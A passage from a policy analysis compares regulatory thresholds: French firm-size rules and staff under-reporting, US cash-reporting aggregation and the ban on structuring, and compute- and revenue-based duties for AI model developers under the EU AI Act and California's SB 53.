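The main argument for basing duties on risk alone is that the harm to an individual does not depend on the organisation's size. Someone wrongly rejected for a job or a loan by a faulty tool loses as much at a small firm as at a large one, and usually cannot judge how carefully the firm uses AI. Most companies in the EU are SMEs, so exempting them would also exempt most employers.

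A deployer's size is a poor guide to total harm when many deployers use the same product. Bradford's break-even formula could justify exempting small firms, since a firm with 20 applicants can cause much less harm in total than one with 20,000. But if 1,000 small firms each screen 20 applicants with the same faulty tool, the tool affects 20,000 people, as many as it would at one large employer. Exempting small firms would remove the oversight for all of them.

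The Act deals with this partly by making the provider responsible for the expensive work, whose cost it can spread across all 1,000 customers. The deployer is left mostly with oversight and notices, which take less time in a firm with fewer applicants. The case for uniform deployer duties is therefore fairly strong, and stronger than it was for Colorado's original law, which left more of the expensive work to deployers. The case is weakest for the small firm that becomes a provider by repurposing a chatbot, which bears a provider's fixed costs with no customers to share them.

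## French staff thresholds and American cash reports: measured avoidance of a line

The EU AI Act's duties on deployers do not depend on a deployer's size, but two older rules show how people respond to legal thresholds. French labour law adds duties for employers with 50 or more staff, and American law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Both rules have produced decades of records, though neither concerns AI.

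### How economists measure bunching

For most of the 2000s and 2010s, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan, and a works council with its own budget. It also faced higher costs if it laid off ten or more people at once. If these duties are a burden, some firms will stay at 49 employees to avoid them.

Nobody can observe how large a firm would have been without the rule, so economists compare the actual number of firms at each size with the number they would expect. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size rises, following a power law in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−β. In France β is about 1.8. Suppose 1,000 firms have 40 employees. The curve predicts 694 firms with 49 employees and 669 with 50. If the actual numbers are 1,100 and 400, there are 406 more firms than predicted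 at 49 and 269 fewer at 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used this approach to estimate what the French duties cost. They had tax records for 1995 to 2007, and their main estimates come from manufacturing firms with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. They found a bulge in the number of firms starting at about 46 employees, then a gap until about 59, and fewer firms than the curve predicted at every larger size.

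The permanent drop above 59 matters most for the estimate. A fixed cost would produce a bulge and a gap, but larger firms would then return to the original curve. A cost that rises with each worker makes every large firm somewhat smaller, which lowers the rest of the curve. In the model of Garicano and colleagues, the size of the drop is:

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

T is the number of firms above the gap as a share of what the original curve predicts, and τ is the cost of labour with the duties divided by its cost without them. θ describes how output grows with staff. At 0.8, the value in the main estimate, 10% more workers produce about 8% more output. If the duties add 2.3% to labour costs, T is 1.023^−4, or 0.91, so there are about 9% fewer firms at each size above the gap. Garicano and colleagues inferred the 2.3% from this drop. Their estimate would be 5.9% with θ at 0.5 and 0.7% with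 θ at 0.9.

### What the French duties cost, and who paid

The estimated fixed cost was negative, at −0.94 of an average worker's wage, but the total cost is still positive. For a firm with 50 employees, it is 50 × 0.023 − 0.94 = 0.21 of a wage, or about €6,700. For a firm with 200, it is about €117,000.

Garicano and colleagues suggest that the required record-keeping may help firms organise their work better. The negative figure could also mean that the model predicts a larger bulge than the data contain. Either way, Bradford's argument for exempting small firms does not fit these duties, because with a fixed cost of zero his break-even formula leaves no group worth exempting, provided the duty's benefit exceeds its variable cost.

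Workers lost most from the rule, and large firms lost too. The duties made large firms want fewer workers, which pushed down wages throughout the economy. Small firms gained because they paid the lower wages and had none of the duties.

If French wages could fall freely, the rule would cost about 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), almost all of it from carrying out the duties. The output lost because people worked at the wrong firms is only 0.02% of GDP, so the bunching itself can do very little economic damage even when the peak at 49 employees is large.

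The better-known estimate, a loss of 3.4% of GDP, assumes that minimum wages and strong unions allow wages to make only 70% of the adjustment. Under that assumption, about 140,000 jobs disappear. An earlier draft by Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1% of GDP with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about wage flexibility.

### Smaller firms, or smaller numbers on a form?

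Employers supplied the staff numbers in the tax records. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recounted staff from social security records, which list each employee's dates and hours of work. They used the tax form's definition of firm size, and the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

Firms' declared staff counts often differed from social security records for innocent reasons. Even well below the threshold, about half of firms declared fewer staff than the records showed, but near 50 employees the share rose to about 70%. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that they declared 49. This pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

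Deliberate under-reporting explains the peak much better than errors in the social security count do. A less accurate count could have blurred a real peak, and Garicano and colleagues had shown that enough measurement error could make the rule's effect almost invisible on a graph. But random errors should go in both directions, and Askenazy and colleagues found no matching steps among firms that declared too many staff.

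Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting could matter much, because employers faced heavy penalties and France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the inspectors were looking for undeclared workers. A firm could register all 55 of its employees for social security and still write 49 on its tax return. The headcount on the return normally had no effect on the firm's taxes, so a false one brought no fine, and the tax authorities did not check it.

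The number was public, though, and was often the only one employees and outside unions could see. The legal headcount used a different formula, which weighted part-time staff by their hours and counted some temporary workers. Employees could not get the records needed to calculate it. In one profit-sharing dispute, which France's highest civil court settled in 2017, the works council's auditor counted 50.31 staff for November 2004 and the employer's auditor counted 49.98.

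In practice, the duties depended on how many staff a firm declared. Among firms with a single site, the share that had a works council or had tried to elect one jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared staff reached 50, but not when the count from social security records reached 50. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalent staff had not filed an election report.

This weakens but does not quite refute the estimate of 3.4% of GDP, which assumes that firms above the threshold comply. Garicano and colleagues report similar results from social security data, because their estimate relies more on the permanent drop than on the peak. Askenazy and colleagues see no break at 50 in their own count, which includes many short jobs that the official full-time equivalent figure omits. However, they did not calculate a new cost for the economy.

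French firms that declared 49 staff later grew about as much as those that declared slightly more than 50. Firms above the 50-employee threshold earned about €1,100 less profit per employee, or €55,000 for a firm of 50. Works councils and profit-sharing account for about €40,000 of this. Some of that money went to the workers, so it was not all lost to the economy.

The French evidence that firms misreport their staff numbers is stronger than the evidence that they limit their growth. The risk of false reporting depends on who else relies on the number. California, New York and Illinois use a company's revenue in their AI laws, and revenue also matters to tax authorities and investors. But platforms themselves supply the user numbers for Europe's threshold of 45 million users.

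A firm about to reach 50 employees could also have split into two companies of 25, though it would have had to keep separate accounts and give up some control. Garicano and colleagues found the break at 50 among independent firms too, so splitting cannot explain all of it. The break became less pronounced when they counted each business group as one firm, which suggests that some groups had arranged their subsidiaries around the threshold. Most of the French duties applied to each company separately, so no general rule required groups to combine their headcounts.

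### How American law adds up cash

The American cash rule needs its aggregation rule because cash is much easier to divide than a company. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 under the Bank Secrecy Act. Banks of any size must file the reports, which help investigators trace the proceeds of crime, but customers don't have to file anything.

Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the official online text of the regulation, all of a bank's American branches count as one institution. The bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that either the cash paid in or the cash paid out totals more than $10,000 in a business day. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

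| Cash transactions by one customer | Must a bank file a report? |
|---|---|
| $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on Tuesday | Yes, if the bank knows they are for the same person |
| $4,000 on Friday night, $4,000 on Saturday and $3,000 on Sunday | Yes, on the same condition, because all of it counts towards Monday |
| A deposit of $6,000 and a withdrawal of $5,000 on Tuesday | No |
| $6,000 on Tuesday and $5,000 on Wednesday | No |
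| $6,000 at one bank and $5,000 at a different bank on Tuesday | No |

Other businesses have a similar duty when customers pay them in cash. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) requires a car dealer, for example, to report more than $10,000 received in one transaction or in "2 or more related transactions". The test is whether the payments belong together, so paying for a car in two halves does not avoid the report.

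Companies with a common owner are harder to deal with, because two restaurants may share only an owner or may be one business with two names. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, issued guidance on this problem in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses* (2012). In 2024, congressional auditors were still asking FinCEN to clarify its aggregation requirements.

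### The ban on splitting, and the honest people it catches

Adding up one day's cash at one bank misses cash spread across several days or banks. American law therefore also forbids customers to break up transactions to avoid a report, which lawyers call structuring, and requires banks to report suspicious patterns.

The ban depends on intent, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) forbids structuring transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. It therefore covers deposits split across days or banks for that purpose, even if no single bank has to file a cash report. Structuring is a crime. It also carries civil penalties, which the FINRA archive of notices to American brokers shows were introduced by amendments in 1987, 15 years after the threshold.

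Because the offence lies in avoiding the report, the money need not come from crime. Suppose a café takes $11,000 in cash each week and the owner deposits it in two halves. This is legal if the reason is that the safe is small, but it is structuring if the reason is to avoid the paperwork of a report, even though the bank sees identical deposits in both cases.

The ban on structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to avoid a report, has hurt honest businesses. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported in 2017 that the Internal Revenue Service had enforced the ban mainly against people and businesses that had earned their money legally. In 2019 Congress limited the agency's seizures for structuring to money that came from a crime or that someone had split up to conceal another crime.

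Suspicious activity reports cover patterns that the daily total misses, such as deposits of $9,500 on ten days in a row. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the whole system, traces the reports' statutory basis to a 1992 law. In testimony to Congress, its analyst Anthony (2026) complained that banks have filed such reports because a transaction was below the $10,000 threshold. A bank can therefore file one kind of report when a small business deposits $10,500 and another kind when it deposits $9,500.

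### The cost of a line that never moved

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the Treasury had never adjusted the $10,000 reporting threshold for inflation. The number of reports filed each year has risen by about 62% since 2002. According to GAO, banks and other institutions filed roughly 167 million reports between 2014 and 2023, and investigators used only a small portion of the reports during the period it reviewed.

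Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Most café owners would never deposit close to that much, so they would have no reason to think about how they divide their deposits. But a criminal could deposit $70,000 in a day without having to split it.

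Published cost figures cover much more than this rule. Orrick (2026) summarises a letter in which members of Congress put the financial sector's annual cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion. That total includes checking customers' identities and monitoring their accounts, so it is a poor guide to what a cash report costs.

The threshold may soon change. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September, the Treasury was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report, as well as rules that take account of how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Such rules would help an established café more than a new one.

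### Who could add up computing jobs?

Rules based on training compute have the same weakness as the cash rule, because a developer could split its computing to stay below a threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting cash and conclude that detecting it is probably practical.

An aggregation rule for computing would need a much longer period than the bank's single day, because training a leading AI model typically takes about 100 days. The test for cash payments to car dealers would suit computing better. Under a similar test, a law could count all the computing used for one AI model as related, however long the work takes and whoever supplies the machines. The law would also have to treat companies under common control as one customer, or a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing itself into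 several companies, as some French business groups seem to have done.

Cloud companies are well placed to add up each customer's computing use, because they already check who their customers are and know how much computing power each one rents. But a cloud company can see only its own sales, just as a bank can see only its own deposits. Seferis and Fist therefore propose that cloud companies report large jobs to a central body, which could combine the figures. The reports could identify customers by a code instead of a name. If, as Seferis and Fist assume, fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, the central body would collect reports from far fewer businesses than FinCEN does.

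They think the main obstacle is political. Unless the United States, the EU and China agree on a common body and procedure, a developer could spread its work across places that do not share information. Cloud companies could voluntarily exchange reports before governments agree, but this would miss any company that did not take part.

A developer that trains models in its own data centre has no outside supplier to report on it. Without inspections or some other independent record, the regulator would have to trust the developer's figure, much as French unions had to trust the number on an employer's tax return.

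Such a system would have little effect on small users if only very large jobs had to be reported. A university might still have to report if the rule added together unrelated projects from all its departments, which is another reason to group computing by model as well as by customer.

Lawmakers could also copy the ban on structuring, but it would be hard to enforce here too. Developers have ordinary reasons to use several suppliers, such as price and the availability of chips, and an investigator would have to tell these apart from a wish to avoid the law. A good aggregation rule makes the motive irrelevant for most purposes, because a developer would have the same total, and the same duties, whether it used three suppliers to save money or to escape notice.

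## The EU's computing threshold for general-purpose models

The EU already regulates some AI models by the total amount of computing used to train them. The rules are in the AI Act, which doesn't distinguish deployers by size, and they apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Organisations that only use those products have no duties under these rules.

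### Two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities and gives no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computing needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a large amount of data.

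The threshold is only indicative. In one of the Commission's examples, a speech transcription model took 10^24 FLOP to train but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing. An unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose even if it is below the threshold. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation, because the smaller models among its original examples came from academic groups and research non-profits. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

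The Act itself sets the second threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above it is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole.

| Training compute | Normal status | Provider's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None under these rules |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
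| Above 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model with systemic risk | All of these, and also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free, open-source models can skip the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the training summary. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The rules also cover providers based outside the EU that offer a model within it. They can cover a model that a company uses only internally, if the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

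### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a law firm's summary, therefore advises providers to estimate the total before a large training run. If a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes 100 days at a steady pace, the total passes 10^25 on day 28. But the provider knows its plan from the start, so it must notify the Commission by day 14, almost three months before the model is finished.

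The provider can use the notification to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, or does not pose systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a rejected argument does not delay them.

It is unclear whether any provider has rebutted the presumption. The European Commission's FAQ explains the procedure but gives no example of a success. Rebutting it should become easier over time, because the most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays the same. But a provider may not want to tell a regulator that its new model is well behind the competition while telling customers the opposite.

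The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant rules, lists criteria including the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

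Designation makes the compute threshold less rigid, but it is slower than applying the threshold. Someone has to notice the model and gather evidence about it, whereas a provider can check its own plans against the 10^25 threshold.

### How to count training compute

A provider can calculate training compute from its hardware or from the size of the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024), or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed.

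Reaching 10^25 operations would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for one week, or 4,100 for 13 weeks. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of full speed, the 13-week run needs about 10,200.

The size method uses a simple approximation:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Two models trained on 15 trillion tokens can fall on different sides of the threshold:

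| Parameters | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| 400 billion | 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

Both resemble real models. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list by the research group Epoch AI, puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and its Llama 3 70B just under the threshold.

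The two methods should give similar answers for the same model, so a regulator can ask for both and compare them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses this check, along with whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large computing clusters. Heim co-wrote the study, which is one of several by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

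Deciding which computing to include is harder. The Act's preamble includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model) and fine-tuning (further training on selected data). Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main run. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, and they thought it impractical to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues would count, by default, all computing that directly contributes to adjusting the released model's parameters.

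Whether to count later training matters only for models near the threshold. If the main run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later training added 14%, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25, and the model would cross the threshold only if later training counted. In 2024, the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year, a rate at which it increases by 14% in about five weeks.

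### When a user who modifies a model becomes its provider

Few companies train a general-purpose model from scratch, but many fine-tune one on their own contracts, medical notes or customer emails. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute.

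One third of the 70-billion-parameter model's training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company's fine-tuning run of 10^21 FLOP is about 0.05% of that. Five or six A100 chips running at full speed could finish the fine-tuning run in a week, while reaching the one-third threshold in a week would take about 11,000 chips.

The company may not know how much computing the original model took, because many providers keep the figure secret. That hardly matters for a run of this size, because an estimate would have to be too high by a factor of about 2,000 to make the run appear to fall below the threshold.

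The rule therefore protects almost every ordinary user, as the Commission intended. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that businesses making only small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". Even above one third, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to outside modifiers. If the original provider trains its model further, it legally remains the same model.

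One third of the original compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because much less training can add or remove important abilities. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour. That would track risk better, but a small company would have to test the model before and after fine-tuning to find out whether it had become a provider, a fixed compliance cost it avoids under the one-third rule.

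Even below one third, a company that fine-tunes a general model to rank job applicants can still become the provider of a high-risk system.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. At the time, the United States also had one, set by an executive order it has since revoked. They started from research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's predictions improve regularly as developers increase its training compute. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and people rely on them more, so failures have larger consequences.

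A compute threshold also spares small firms if it is high enough. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the 10^25 threshold cost tens of millions of euros and said only a handful of companies made such models.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, does much less to protect small firms. If training with 10^25 FLOP costs €30 million, then at the same price per operation 10^23 FLOP costs €300,000, which many start-ups can afford. If documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary cost €50,000, they would add 17% to the start-up's training bill but less than 0.2% to the larger provider's. These costs are invented, but they illustrate why the Commission had reason to keep academic models out and to limit what it asks of modifiers.

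Heim and Koessler also argued that compute thresholds are hard to avoid in a harmful way, because a provider that uses less computing to escape the duties will normally end up with a weaker model, which poses less risk. Similarly, in Kaplow's model of exemptions, firms that cut their output to stay exempt sometimes reduced total harm. By contrast, a French employer that declared 49 staff instead of 55 escaped duties without changing the firm.

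In their scheme, a compute threshold determines which providers must notify the authorities and test their models. The test results then help determine which safeguards the models need, because compute alone would single out some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

### Where the link to capability has weakened

The argument about avoidance holds only if a model's capability closely tracks its training compute. Erben and colleagues found that this connection had weakened, for several reasons. Models now gain ability from extra computing while they answer a question, from synthetic data, and from learning from their own attempts during training. Providers also update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a new version of an old one.

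The same amount of training compute can therefore produce models with very different abilities. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after the main run could raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. At the low end, the 70-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold, but its official compute total would barely change. The law would treat it as an ordinary general-purpose model unless the Commission designated it.

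Computing at the time of use creates a different problem, because the provider does not fully control it. A hospital that pays for a long computation on every difficult case gets more capability from the same model than a shop that pays for quick replies. The provider has to decide which use to assume when it assesses the model's risks, possibly before it has any customers.

Lawmakers could add duties based on the computing used to run a model, but some of the burden might then fall on cloud companies and deployers, which the training threshold does not burden. *Beyond Training* also warns that checking individual queries intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking a training run. It concludes that training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine but are not enough on their own.

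Secrecy makes all of these problems harder to study. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering, and Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek was the only maker of such models to have shared detailed information about its training. They relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They also say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

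They still preferred compute to the alternatives, but only for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not for marking a fixed level of capability. The threshold would therefore have to rise as the leading models grow.

A drawback of this approach is that a model is no less dangerous after newer ones push it out of the top 20. If it could help someone attack a hospital's computers when it was new, it can probably still do so two years later, unless defences have improved. A relative threshold makes more sense if the main worry is the unknown abilities of new models than if it is the misuse of abilities that people already understand.

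### How many models are above 10^25

Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. The 33 came from about a dozen developers, including the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

The number in 2026 is certainly higher, but it can only be estimated roughly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027. Only two of the 33 were estimated to be that large, so if the projection is right, at least 60 models will have passed 10^25 by then. Epoch's low scenario of 10 models above 10^26 would put the minimum at about 40, and its high scenario of 80 would put it at about 110.

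The number of models with extra duties under the Act will be different, because providers have withdrawn some models from the EU or never offered them there. Providers that released a model in the EU before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually give an official count.

Most of the estimates are too imprecise to show whether a particular model is above the threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred the compute from the model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch checked the method on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the threshold.

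This also makes bunching very hard to detect. If estimates can be off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. French economists could check employers' declared staff numbers against social security records, but nobody outside the industry has comparable records of training runs. Frontier companies are unlikely to bunch below 10^25, since their models are already far larger. Smaller providers that could manage with slightly less computing have more reason to stay just under the threshold.

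### Should the Commission move the threshold?

The threshold is still 10^25, as *Beyond Training* confirmed in September 2026, although the Act requires the Commission to adjust it when technology makes that necessary. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms produce the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But there are also reasons to raise it: cheaper computing brings more companies, including smaller ones, above it, and experience may show that models near the threshold are fairly safe.

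If the aim is to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, the threshold was already too low in mid-2025. It will look much lower by 2030, when 235 notable models will exceed even 10^26, according to Epoch AI's median projection. There is a good case for raising it if the Commission is ready to designate smaller models that turn out to be unusually capable. Otherwise, a higher threshold would leave out more models that are capable but trained with less compute.

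Any threshold also depends on accurate figures from providers. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, and that the Commission's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. In November, several civil-society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the ability to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

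### Using capability as the trigger

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities" according to suitable technical methods. A model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have them, so compute is only evidence of capability. The EU could drop the presumption and rely on tests alone, which would cover small models with dangerous abilities and exempt large models that lack them.

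But test results come late, which is why Heim and Koessler rejected them as a first filter. The results also depend on the provider's choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. If capability alone triggered the duties, those choices would also determine which duties the provider has.

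Duties triggered by a model's capabilities could discourage testing. Suppose a thorough test costs €1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing an ability that brings duties costing €10 million. A provider that tests expects to pay €1 million + 0.3 × €10 million = €4 million, while one that doesn't test pays nothing. New York employers have a similar reason not to commission a bias audit.

The worry is plausible, but it is based more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence of how AI companies behave. Companies also test models to satisfy customers, avoid lawsuits and find faults before release. These motives are probably weakest for rare, severe risks, which would mostly harm people who are not customers.

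The compute presumption largely reverses the incentive not to test. Above 10^25, a provider has the extra duties whether or not it finds anything, and convincing test results may help it escape them. In the example, a provider that doesn't test would pay the full €10 million, while one that does would expect to pay €4 million if the Commission accepted a good result as a rebuttal. Below 10^25, providers are still discouraged from testing, because a provider that finds a dangerous ability creates evidence for designating it.

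Compute is therefore the better basis for deciding who must test, and capability for deciding which safeguards follow. But if a good result lifts duties, providers have a reason to choose easy tests. To prevent this, the Commission would have to set the tests or run them itself, which it has had the power to do since August. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 60 or more models are above the threshold, that is roughly one staff member for every two models.

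## California, New York and Illinois: computing power combined with revenue

The EU's strictest rules for AI models depend mainly on training compute. California, New York and Illinois also consider the developer's revenue, so a company has the full set of duties only if it has trained a very large model and earns more than $500 million a year. All three states' laws bind developers, so a hospital or bank that merely uses such a model has no duties under them.

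### Two tests in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It was the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). These risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

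Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Anyone who has trained one, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If its revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has more to do:

| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
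|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and give them an anonymous channel |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
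| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer can put them in the model card, a description that many companies already publish with a new model, so this duty should add little work.

The framework takes more work. A large developer explains in it how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The state does not prescribe the methods, but the developer must follow the framework it publishes, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days.

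The rule in the last row of the table considerably weakens the lower tier. A smaller frontier developer that hides a serious incident breaks the law but can't be fined under the statute, though an employee it punished for speaking up could sue. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers. The statute places it on all frontier developers, but their description may prove close to the practical effect.

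### Four invented developers

| Developer | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI lab | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $4 billion | All |
| Research start-up | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $60 million | Basic duties, without fines |
| Electronics manufacturer | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 billion | None |
| University spin-off | 10^24 FLOP | $5 million | None |

The start-up has spent its investors' money on a model nearly as large as the lab's, but it is not required to have a framework. The manufacturer earns five times as much as the lab but has no duties, because revenue matters only once a company has passed the compute test.

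The law adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, companies it controls, and companies that share an owner with it. If a group with $2 billion in revenue took control of the start-up, the start-up would immediately become a large frontier developer. An investor that bought a minority stake without gaining control would not change the start-up's status. Revenue from any business counts, so if the manufacturer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have the full duties because of its television sales.

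Using the previous year's revenue creates a delay. If the start-up's revenue jumped to $1.5 billion in 2027, it would still have only the basic duties until January 2028, although millions of people might already be using its model.

Companies that modify a lab's model are well protected because the statute, as worded, covers a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 10^21 FLOP is far below that threshold. It also doesn't need to know how much computing the lab used, whereas under the EU's one-third test it would.

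The same wording seems to leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to another, which adds 5 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company used 10^26. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so they could probably treat two cooperating companies as one developer. SB 53's own definitions include nothing similar.

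### How California chose its lines

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that most supporters of SB 1047, California's earlier bill, saw the 10^26 figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. The figure did not come from research showing that models become dangerous at that point.

SB 1047 would have gone much further than SB 53 by requiring safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits. Critics objected that as computing became cheaper, more and more models would exceed 10^26 operations, so legislators limited the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

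A cost test works like a compute threshold that rises as prices fall. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, so that both tests initially cover the same models. If the price of computing halves, a model needs more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP to cost over $100 million, and one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is exempt. The cost test therefore excludes models that are cheap to train, even though cheaper training does not make a model safer.

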